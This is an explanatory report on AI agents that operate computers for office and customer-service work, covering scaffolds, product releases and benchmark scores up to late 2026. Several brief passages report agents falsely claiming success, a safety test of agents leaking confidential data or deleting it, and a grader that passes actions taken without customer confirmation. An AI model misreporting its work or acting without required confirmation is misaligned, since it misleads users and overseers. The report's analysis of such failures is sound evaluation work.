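# AI agents that use computers to do remote knowledge work: test results, reliability and evidence from deployment

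## What is a computer-using agent, and what work is it tested on?

A computer-using agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on a computer by observing the screen or the files and acting through mouse, keyboard, code or other tools. It uses the kind of model that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. The agent can open a spreadsheet, correct the figures and send the file itself, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person then has to act on.

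Developers aim these systems largely at remote knowledge work, which is paid work that people do entirely on a computer, such as bookkeeping, document preparation, design, analysis or customer support. In principle, an agent that used a computer as well as a skilled person could do any of this work. Researchers mostly measure how close current agents are to that level with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies have also begun to test agents by using them for real work.

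### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a customer writes to a company that she has moved. An employee asks the agent in ordinary language to enter the new address in the customer database and email the customer a confirmation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, lists updating customer records among the tedious tasks the model can take over.

The agent then enters a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. In the perception step, the surrounding software adds a screenshot or the contents of a file to the model's context (the text and images the model can draw on at that moment). Here the screenshot shows the search page of the customer database. The model works out in writing what to do next and outputs an action, such as a click in the search box. The software carries out the click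 and takes a new screenshot, and on the next turn the model types the customer's name. If the results show two customers with that name, the model compares both with the account number in the email and picks one. The loop then repeats as the agent opens the record, changes the address, saves it, checks that the save went through, opens the mail program, and writes and sends a message.

One turn of the loop is a step. The address change might need twenty steps, and longer work needs hundreds. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 everyday and professional tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the benchmark's first version. Length matters because mistakes persist. If the agent saves the address in the wrong record at step eight, the address stays there unless a later observation reveals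 the error and the model corrects it.

The loop ends when the model concludes that the task is complete or that it needs the user. Because an agent may wrongly report success, for example on a form it never submitted, designers require it to stop and ask at certain points. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to seek confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and to turn to the user for login details. Newer systems interrupt less. In Codex, OpenAI's agent software for programming and other computer work, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and keep working on the parts that do not depend on the answer. According to OpenAI, it proceeds on sensible assumptions if no reply comes, but waits when the decision is consequential.

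### Acting through the screen and acting through code

The address change above was made through the graphical interface (the windows, buttons and forms that a person sees and clicks). This approach is attractive because it works with almost any software made for people. When Anthropic released the first version of the capability, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the aim as teaching the model general computer skills instead of building a special tool for each task. Franzen (2026) similarly writes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that with GPT-6 Astra, developers no longer have to build a separate connection for every application the system needs.

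Such a connection is usually called an API (application programming interface), and it lets one program send commands directly to another. With an API, the agent could change the address in a single command that names the customer number and the new street. If four hundred customers had moved, it could write a short script and run it once, instead of making thousands of clicks in the graphical interface and taking a screenshot after each. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026) that running code and terminal commands can accomplish almost any computer task for a user who knows how. He had therefore long regarded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a general agent in disguise.

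Many company systems offer no API, or none that an employee may use. Clicking is slow, and early agents were clumsy at it. In 2024 Anthropic listed scrolling, dragging and zooming as actions that were still difficult for Claude. Most current products therefore combine both methods. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a follow-up post for businesses, describes a model that writes code and also works through ordinary applications that have no API. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork began with files, and the company later added a browser to the desktop app, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* explains. An agent that uses both methods might read the customer's email through a direct connection, click through an old database, and send the reply through the direct connection.

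### What the scaffold adds

A model on its own only turns input into output. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. This division was clear in Anthropic's first computer-use release. Simon Willison (2024) noted that day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, that developers had to provide the computer themselves and send the model screenshots of the computer's current state.

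Scaffolds have since taken on much more, including managing the model's memory. A model's context has a fixed size, and a task of several hundred steps can overflow it. Usually the model summarises the earlier part of the session and continues from the summary, which may omit a detail that matters later. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex, in which the model keeps notes from one stretch of context to the next and can search the earlier stretches for a requirement that the notes left out.

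The scaffold also controls permissions. Administrators can limit an agent to approved websites and applications, and a second automated check can review risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI ran its models on an internal safety test with situations such as exposing confidential information or deleting data. The failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, was 22.0% without the automatic review and 4.3% with it. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold and settings, and the same model may do better or worse in another product.

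### From the first public systems to late 2026

Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024 and warned that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own web browser, at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI integrated it into ChatGPT that July as ChatGPT agent, according to *Introducing Operator* (2025).

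In January 2026 the emphasis moved from browsing to office files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could read, analyse, change and create files on the user's own computer, and was initially available to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). In February Perplexity, an AI search company, released an agent with a virtual computer. OpenAI built computer use directly into a general model, GPT-5.4 (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*). In July Cowork became available in web browsers and on phones. Its tasks now ran in the cloud by default, so a user could start a job on one device and follow it on another (Bonggolto, 2026, *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work*).

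OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with computer use as a leading feature. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that AI computer use was still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer. Anthropic stopped treating its agent, Cowork, as a separate product and merged it with ordinary chat, for individual subscribers in September and for large organisations on 23 October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), a conversation starts as a chat and moves to a cloud computer when the request requires code or files.

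The models inside these products change faster than the products. Anthropic's current top models date from 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, offered to everyone as Fable with extra safeguards and to approved organisations as Mythos. OpenAI's current models are GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists both as available in Codex, the API and ChatGPT Work, the company's workplace product. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) recorded the release on 17 November. Careful studies take months, so many published results are for models at least one generation older than these.

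### What the tests contain

Early benchmarks consisted of short tasks. WebArena uses offline copies of shops, forums and similar sites, while WebVoyager sends agents to live sites such as Amazon. The first OSWorld covers whole desktop systems, and its median task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 raised that to about 1.6 hours. Its tasks fall into seven professional domains. Research and education together with creative production make up over 40% of the tasks, and the rest include engineering, business and finance, and administrative work.

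In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial in a PDF, operating an old reimbursement portal, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim requires. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and a simulated user will answer if the agent asks. The tasks resemble office work, but practitioners supplied few of them directly. XLANG Lab estimates that its own trained annotators supplied about 90% of them, after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself.

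In other benchmarks, the agent has to either resolve a customer service case under a company's rules or produce a complete piece of work, such as a design or a report.

### How a task gets its score

For work inside software, a program usually grades the agent by checking the final state, such as whether the database holds the new address or whether the sent folder contains one message to the right person. An agent that clicked and an agent that wrote code can therefore earn the same credit. However, the program checks only what its developers thought of. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a program that checks only the waypoints would also pass a driving route.

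Some qualities are hard to check this way, such as whether an email suits the occasion or an edited picture looks right. For these, researchers can use an AI judge, a model that decides in place of people whether the work is acceptable. AI judges are cheap and fast, but they make errors. XLANG Lab limited its judges to yes-or-no checklists, tested each one on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar, and let AI judges account for only 11.53% of the total score.

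The third method is human judgement, which suits open-ended work best. A person opens the finished file and decides whether it is acceptable, often by comparing it with a professional's version of the same assignment. This comes closest to what a client does, but it is slow and expensive, and two judges may disagree.

Scores from a final-state check come in two forms, and confusing them leads to serious misreadings. Suppose the address change has ten checkpoints, each a condition that the final state must meet:

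1. The correct customer's record is the one that changed.
2. The street is right.
3. The postcode is right.
4. The old address is in the record's history.
5. The other fields are as they were.
6. No other customer's record has changed.
7. A confirmation email is in the sent folder.
8. It went to the customer's current email address.
9. It states the new address correctly.
10. It went out only once.

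An agent whose only mistake is sending the email twice meets nine of the ten checkpoints. If the checkpoints are weighted equally, its partial score is 90%. Strict completion, which XLANG Lab calls binary completion, counts only tasks with every checkpoint met, so the agent scores zero. The two measures can differ widely over a whole benchmark. An agent that makes one such mistake on every task has a partial score of 90% and a strict completion score of zero. Another agent that completes half the tasks perfectly and meets no checkpoints on the rest scores 50% on both. An employer might well prefer the second agent, provided someone can tell which tasks it finished, because the first leaves a mistake to find in every task.

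Partial scores are still useful because they distinguish an agent that nearly finished a task from one that never started. But they can be much higher than completion rates, so readers need to know which is being reported. The best agent in the original OSWorld 2.0 paper had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, on a subset of the same benchmark, is also a partial score.

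### Task, deliverable and job

In these tests, a task is a piece of work with a stated goal and an end, such as one expense claim. A deliverable is the file or product that a client or employer receives, and it succeeds if that person accepts it. An agent can meet every checkpoint in a task and still produce a report that a manager sends back, because the checkpoints didn't cover everything the manager cares about. A job, such as bookkeeping, involves doing many different tasks, deciding which ones need doing, noticing when a request makes no sense, and taking responsibility for the result.

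A customer's account in Anthropic's October announcement shows how easily a finished deliverable can be mistaken for an automated job. Paul Simpson, finance chief of LifeMoves, said that with under ten minutes of prompting, Claude had worked through stacks of public budgets and produced a report that would have taken his team weeks. This is a testimonial on a vendor's page, with no account of how anyone checked the report. Taken at face value, it describes a deliverable that the client accepted, but not the loss of a job, since LifeMoves planned to use the report in its own strategy and budget, which its staff still had to work on. An employer can also cut a job that isn't fully automatable. If agents take over a quarter of the tasks in a team of four, the employer may keep three people, or keep all four and give them more to do.

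## How well do agents complete tasks in real software?

The best agents now complete more short tasks in desktop programs than the people researchers first tested on those tasks. The same agents finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour or two, though they often do a good part of the work on the rest.

### Two-minute tasks on a desktop

The usual test of short tasks is OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in 2024. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, the Chrome browser and the Thunderbird mail program. A task might ask the agent to change a browser setting or fill in a spreadsheet column. Each task is graded pass or fail, so an OSWorld score is the share of tasks the agent fully completes.

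Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. The students completed 72.36%, and the median task took them a little under two minutes. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-4 that read a text list of the elements on the screen, completed 12.24%.

Models took about two years to overtake the students. Anthropic's first computer-use model, working from screenshots, scored 14.9% in October 2024, and OpenAI's first agent scored 38.1% three months later. In July 2025 the benchmark's developers issued a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. It still has 369 tasks, but the developers fixed more than 300 faults in them, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% on the corrected version in March 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) published a comparison that listed GPT-5.5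 at 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, which means Fable 5 still fails about 55 of the 369 tasks.

The comparison with people is rough. The students were new to the software, and someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably pass more tasks. The students also took the test before it was corrected, so any task that a fault made impossible would have lowered their score. The scores do show that current models are better than newcomers at two-minute tasks.

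Scores on web tasks have also risen, but they depend on the test. WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, has 812 tasks on copies of websites. An agent that ran on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of them, and people completed 78.24%. OpenAI's first agent reached 58.1% in January 2025, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on WebArena-Verified, a corrected version. Online-Mind2Web, by Xue and colleagues (2025), has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of those, and OpenAI later reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4. Grading may explain part of the 25-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores. WebArena's programs check for an exact result, whereas people or an AI judge decide whether an Online-Mind2Web attempt succeeded.

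### A simulated company

At the end of 2024, Frank F. Xu and colleagues introduced TheAgentCompany, an early attempt to test agents on something closer to office work. It simulates a small software firm with a code repository, a file store, a project board and a chat server. Its 175 tasks come from programming, project management, finance, human resources and administration. An agent that lacks information can message a colleague played by another language model. The best agent at first, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3%.

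Those models are long out of date, but the scoring rule is still worth knowing. Xu and colleagues gave half of a task's credit in proportion to the checkpoints met, and withheld the other half unless the agent met every one:

partial score = ½ × (checkpoints met ÷ all checkpoints) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that met nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints would score 45% under this rule but 90% under OSWorld 2.0, which has no such penalty. Partial scores from different benchmarks may therefore measure quite different things.

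### OSWorld 2.0 and longer work

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that leads OSWorld 2.0, built the benchmark because it thought high scores on the original OSWorld overstated real progress. The original tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications, and an agent can usually pass them with a short, self-contained series of actions. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks. A skilled person needs more than an hour to complete 69.6% of them, and 64.8% require at least two applications or online services, going by the instructions alone.

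The designers put most of their effort into building the environment for each task. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes 31 websites that run on the testers' own servers, among them an email service, a bank, a team chat and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. On these sites, every agent starts from the same records, and a program can read the outcome directly from the site's data. Live sites are less suitable for testing because they change their layout, block automated visitors and cannot be reset.

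Each task begins in a workspace that looks as if someone has been using it. It contains files, open browser tabs, old messages and account records, with names, dates and amounts that match across them. Much of the information the agent needs is in this material rather than in the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the user and answers the agent's questions only from a short list of facts that the designers wrote for the task.

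Only 10 of the 108 tasks include messages that arrive midway and change what the user needs, and only 6 depend on asking the user a question. By comparison, the agent has to combine evidence from several sources in 46 tasks, work out something nobody has stated in 43, and choose between conflicting or outdated information in 39. A high score is mainly evidence that an agent can handle long, scattered paperwork and detailed visual work, and weaker evidence that it can cope with interruptions.

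Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which the agent may meet in any order. Two people who had not designed a given task completed it from beginning to end to make sure it was possible. Several leading agents then attempted it, which exposed solutions that the checkpoints wrongly rejected and shortcuts that they wrongly accepted. The designers revised the tasks that had problems and dropped those they couldn't fix.

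### The reimbursement claim, step by step

The expense task from the previous section shows how much work a short request can involve. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, quotes the user's request as "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." ExpenseFlow imitates an ageing company portal.

The company's guide to expense claims is already open when the agent starts. The agent has to read the policy sections first to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload. The portal also requires personal details that the user hasn't supplied. They appear in a report that the same employee submitted earlier, so the agent has to think of looking for them in old reports and then find the right one.

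Next, the agent has to work out the right amount to claim. It must match the receipts and electronic tickets in the mailbox with the travel charges in the bank account, and decide which charges belong to this claim. It also has to save the supporting documents in a format that it can attach.

While the agent is working, a new email can arrive that changes the claim. An agent that notices the email must revise its plan and recheck entries that were correct when it made them. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent cannot resolve by searching. The designers expect it to ask about the inconsistency, as a careful employee would, before it reviews the form and sends it.

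An agent that did all of this except read the late email might well earn most of the credit, but the accounts department would receive a claim for the wrong thing. Much of the disagreement about these agents is about whether the progress or the useless claim matters more.

### What the first results showed

In its own tests, XLANG Lab allowed each agent up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, completing 20.6% of the tasks. It used the highest setting for reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it acts) and could send several actions at once. When it could send only one action at a time, its strict completion rate fell to 18.5%. The weakest models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks.

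Partial scores and strict completion rates did not always rank the models in the same order. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. On the public leaderboard that Snorkel AI, a data company, hosts on its *OSWORLD 2.0* page, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%. Its strict completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

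XLANG Lab's records of the attempts suggest one reason why GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than its partial score would predict. It spent 78% of its effort on code, direct connections and file operations, and did well when the data were neatly structured. It did worse when a requirement could be found only by going through the screens. Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between code and the graphical interface, and kept better track of what the interface showed. XLANG Lab had only one attempt per model, and treats this as a description, not proof of a cause.

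GPT-5.5's strict completion rate was 13.0% whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, working one action at a time, rose from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13.0% with 300, then gained less than a percentage point with 500.

### Scores since June

Newer models have done much better, but their makers changed the test over time and did not all report the same measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI published a partial score of 62.6% but no strict score. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, ran the model itself and got 62.7% partial and 27.3% strict.

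Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the technical document that accompanied its release, reported a "first-attempt success rate" of 70.57%. This was almost certainly a partial score rather than the share of tasks completed. Steel.dev lists it as a partial score, and Anthropic's later figures support that reading. When the company tested Opus 5 again for the next card, the model had a partial score of 75.4% and completed 39.6% of the tasks.

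Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September. Anthropic used the benchmark developers' new August release of the tasks with their later corrections, and added fixes to the set-up and grading scripts that it had reported to them. Averaged over five runs, Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of the tasks, or about 45 of 108. These figures may slightly understate the model's ability, because it received zero whenever its safeguards interrupted a task. Anthropic warns that the results are not directly comparable with those on earlier releases.

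In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks in the August release that work without internet access. For comparison, it gave 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, and said that the benchmark's developers had produced the Claude result under the official settings, without Anthropic's changes. The post gives no strict completion rate for any of the three models.

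The table groups the scores by the version of the test. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Model | Source of the score | Version of the test | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | *OSWORLD 2.0* | June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWORLD 2.0* | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public leaderboard | Release not stated | 27.3% | 62.7% |
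| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Public leaderboard | Release not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Public leaderboard | Release not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August release with further fixes | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release with further fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release with further fixes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
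| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | August release, offline subset | – | 65.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Steel.dev | August release, offline subset | – | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI | August release, offline subset | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline subset | – | 72.6% |

Claude Opus 5 can be compared across three of the groups. Its partial score ranges from 68.3% to 77.7%, and its strict completion from 31.4% to 44.3%. The leaderboard lists two results for it at maximum effort with no explanation for the difference, which may come from a change of release between them. The spread for this model is wider than the gap between most neighbouring models.

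Opus 5's scores on both tests also allow a rough comparison of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 in Anthropic's test, and Astra scored 2.4 points higher than Opus 5 on the offline subset. The gap between Fable 5.1's 77.9% and Astra's 72.6% may therefore come almost entirely from differences between the tests.

The same method helps to show how much of the progress since June came from better agents. The best partial score rose by 23 points between Opus 4.8 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Opus 5 both before and after the tasks changed, and their partial scores rose by about seven and five points, even though the models were the same. That leaves roughly 16 to 18 points for better agents. In Anthropic's July results, Opus 4.8 scored 55.7% and Opus 5 scored 70.6%, which supports this estimate.

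### The newest models

Google announced its current model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It scored 69.2% on the offline subset, slightly behind Opus 5, although Google reported the best of three runs, which tends to be higher than the average.

Three other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, appear on neither the public leaderboard nor Steel.dev's list. Their makers describe them in general terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 mentions gains in computer use over Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. OpenAI lists computer use among the improvements in GPT-6.2. These models are unlikely to score below their predecessors, and the best strict completion rate today is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, though it is unclear by how much.

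### Other tests of long office work

Agents' Last Exam (2026) is the benchmark most similar to OSWorld 2.0. It also consists of long professional tasks whose outcomes a program or fixed rule can verify, but the agent can use commands, code, web access and direct connections as well as the screen. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks, according to XLANG Lab. The benchmark therefore measures professional work on a computer more than the ability to operate graphical software.

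Its scores need the same care. OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, but did not state whether these are shares of tasks passed or average credit. Snorkel AI's summary of version 1.1 gives pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 4. GPT-6.2 Astra is the successor to GPT-6 Astra and is unlikely to be 12 points worse at this work, so the tasks, the measure or both probably differ, and the two sets of scores can't be used to show a trend. The version 1.1 pass rates, all just under half, are still the best available evidence on the newest models.

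AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents in a simulated company with 47 applications, which they use through APIs rather than a screen. The agent receives one instruction and must find the right commands, follow several layers of company policy and ignore information planted to mislead it. An agent passes a task only if it has met every condition by the end. OpenAI lists scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Opus 5 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

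Agents that can operate the tools still fail many tasks in which they must find out for themselves what the user and the company require. They do not do far better on AutomationBench, where there is nothing to click, which suggests that clumsiness with a mouse, a common explanation for failure, is not the main problem. Direct access to applications is not difficult in itself either. On Toolathlon Verified, a set of 108 shorter office tasks with tools from 32 applications, Anthropic measured a 77.8% success rate for Fable 5.1, again by checking the results.

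### Is computer use solved?

The strongest evidence that agents can complete tasks in real software comes from OSWorld-Verified. *OSWORLD 2.0* concedes that the 83.5% it cites for Opus 4.8 suggests desktop computer use is largely solved, but argues that the tasks are too short to support that conclusion. Models have also become very good at basic perception. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to locate the right button or field in a screenshot of professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer-use model, and Forlini reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke of the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

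In June, XLANG Lab concluded that agents were "still far from professional-level computer use". The best strict completion rate was then 20.6%, and success rates fell towards zero on the longest tasks. The best rate has since roughly doubled, but an employer still could not leave an agent unsupervised if it completes only about two in five tasks correctly.

Judging by Opus 4.8's results, slightly more than half of this disagreement comes from the choice between strict and partial scoring. The model completed 83.5% of the short tasks and 20.6% of the long ones under strict scoring, a difference of 63 points. Using its partial score of 54.8% for the long tasks reduces the difference to 29 points, which reflects checkpoints that the agent didn't meet.

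For a more recent model, scoring accounts for a larger share of the gap between the short and long tests. Fable 5 completed 85.0% of the short tasks and, in Anthropic's September test, 36.1% of the long ones, with a partial score of 72.9%. Scoring therefore accounts for 37 of the 49 points, or three quarters. This estimate is rough because Anthropic did not use the original version of the long test. A larger share still makes sense, because as agents meet more of the checkpoints, partial scores make the problem look nearly solved even though agents leave most of the tasks unfinished.

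The tasks that agents fail to complete are usually well short of finished. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks, which contribute 41.7 points to its partial score of 77.9%. The remaining 36.2 points come from the other 58.3% of tasks, an average credit of 62% each. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so if they all carried equal weight, a typical unfinished task would have about ten unmet. Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on the tasks it failed to complete, so performance on unfinished tasks has improved as well.

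The organisations that track the benchmark disagree about which score to put first. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts strict completion and keeps the partial score in its data file. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it considers strict rates too low to tell them apart well. The choice can change which agent ranks higher. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score of 69.6% and strict completion of 39.3% on the public leaderboard. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a higher partial score, at 73.0%, but lower strict completion, at 28.3%.

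Strict completion is the better guide to whether an agent can do a job unattended, because nobody will be there to complete the ten missing checkpoints. Partial scores are more informative when a person plans to finish the work.

One weakness of strict completion as a measure is that people do not reach 100% either. Annotators completed every OSWorld 2.0 task, which proved the tasks were possible, but they did so while checking the benchmark. An office worker seeing the expense claim for the first time might also miss the late email. The students in the original OSWorld failed more than a quarter of tasks that took about two minutes, and it is hard to believe that newcomers would do much better at meeting all 27 conditions of a task lasting an hour and a half. An agent with a strict completion rate of 42% could therefore be closer to an ordinary person's performance than it appears. Settling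 this would require working professionals to attempt the same 108 tasks once each, under the same rule.

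## How well do agents handle customer-service cases in tests?

The best agents now solve nearly all the simulated phone-support cases in one widely used test and about nine in ten of its retail cases. They solve only about half of the cases that require finding the answer in a bank's internal documents.

Customer service is harder than just operating software because customers reveal facts gradually, often only when asked. Company policy also forbids some of what they want, so refusing can be right. And many of the agent's actions, such as cancelling a booking, are hard to undo.

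### How τ-bench works

The best-known test is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, released in June 2024. It has 115 cases at an online shop and 50 at an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). All the customers, orders and flights are invented.

Each case runs as follows:

1. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It receives a private instruction with the customer's identity, wishes and second choices, which the agent never sees.
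2. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. The tools are direct commands, so there is no screen to read.
3. The customer makes a request. The agent can then reply or use a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. The customer sees only the replies.
4. When the customer model ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one. It also searches the agent's replies for facts the customer needed, such as a price.

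The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Its wording doesn't affect the score, and the grading doesn't use an AI judge.

The tools enforce some policy rules by returning an error if the agent tries to break them, but other rules exist only in the policy text. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

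Comparing databases is fair only if each case has one correct outcome. The designers therefore ran every retail case more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and looked for ambiguities in the cases it rarely solved.

### A request the agent must partly refuse

In one retail case, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. All three arrived in one order, and the shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to refuse part of the request. According to her private instruction, she will then choose whichever option saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.

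The agent has to find the customer's account and order, look up the cheapest bed and chair, and work out the savings before it changes anything. The exchange would save her $41.64 and the return $54.04. The agent should then explain the rule, give her both figures, get her agreement to the return, and send a single command that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.

If an agent makes the exchange first, it uses up the only change allowed on the order, and Davis loses the larger refund. An agent that returns the bottle immediately leaves the database correct, but fails if it never tells her the $41.64 figure. The policy also requires the customer's explicit confirmation, but the program does not check for it. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that gives both figures and then issues the return without waiting for her answer still passes.

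### Later versions

In the original test, customers could only talk to the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools of their own. If a phone has no data connection, for instance, the agent might check the account, but only the customer can change a setting on the phone. The agent has to explain what to do and work out from the reply whether it helped. Agents scored significantly lower when they had to guide a customer than when they did everything themselves, so part of the difficulty is communication rather than diagnosis.

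Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added a banking test with 698 internal documents. To handle a disputed card payment, an agent may have to find the right policy in these documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in the documents.

The same release added phone calls, with accents, background noise, bad connections and callers who interrupt. The voice cases come from the earlier text benchmark, so the results can be compared directly. Text models solved about 54% of cases without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. The best voice agent solved 51% with clear audio and 38% under realistic conditions. The main problem was that agents misheard names or email addresses, so they couldn't verify the caller's identity and could do nothing else. Barres reported in May that voice agents had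 closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning, but the gap to reasoning models is much larger.

### Scores at release and now

The later scores below come from AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a third-party compilation, and from the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboards run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Some of the newest models may be missing.

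| Cases | Best score at release | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2%, GPT-4o (June 2024) | 91.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Telecom | – | 99.1%, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 |
| Banking | about 25%, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max |

The retail score is weaker evidence of rule-following than it looks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. Its score on the airline cases, where the rules are more arbitrary, fell from about a third to 10.8%.

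The banking cases are a harder test of whether an agent can apply unfamiliar rules. When the test was released, finding the right documents was only part of the problem. Even when Sierra gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to about 40%, and the agents still misread the documents or carried out the wrong steps.

### Wrong answer keys and obliging customers

The original airline scores are seriously flawed because many of the test cases are faulty. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University's HAL project, which evaluates agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 cases, such as a wrong answer key or a contradictory policy. An agent that solved every sound case and none of the faulty ones would score 52%.

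The Princeton team also publishes results for the 26 sound cases alone. For each set, it ranks the nine most robust agents. The highest accuracy among them is 83.1% on the sound cases (Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*) and 58.8% on all 50 (Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*). The two groups may not contain the same agents, but faulty cases probably explain much of the difference. Older airline scores, including GPT-4o's 35.2%, therefore probably understate what the models could do.

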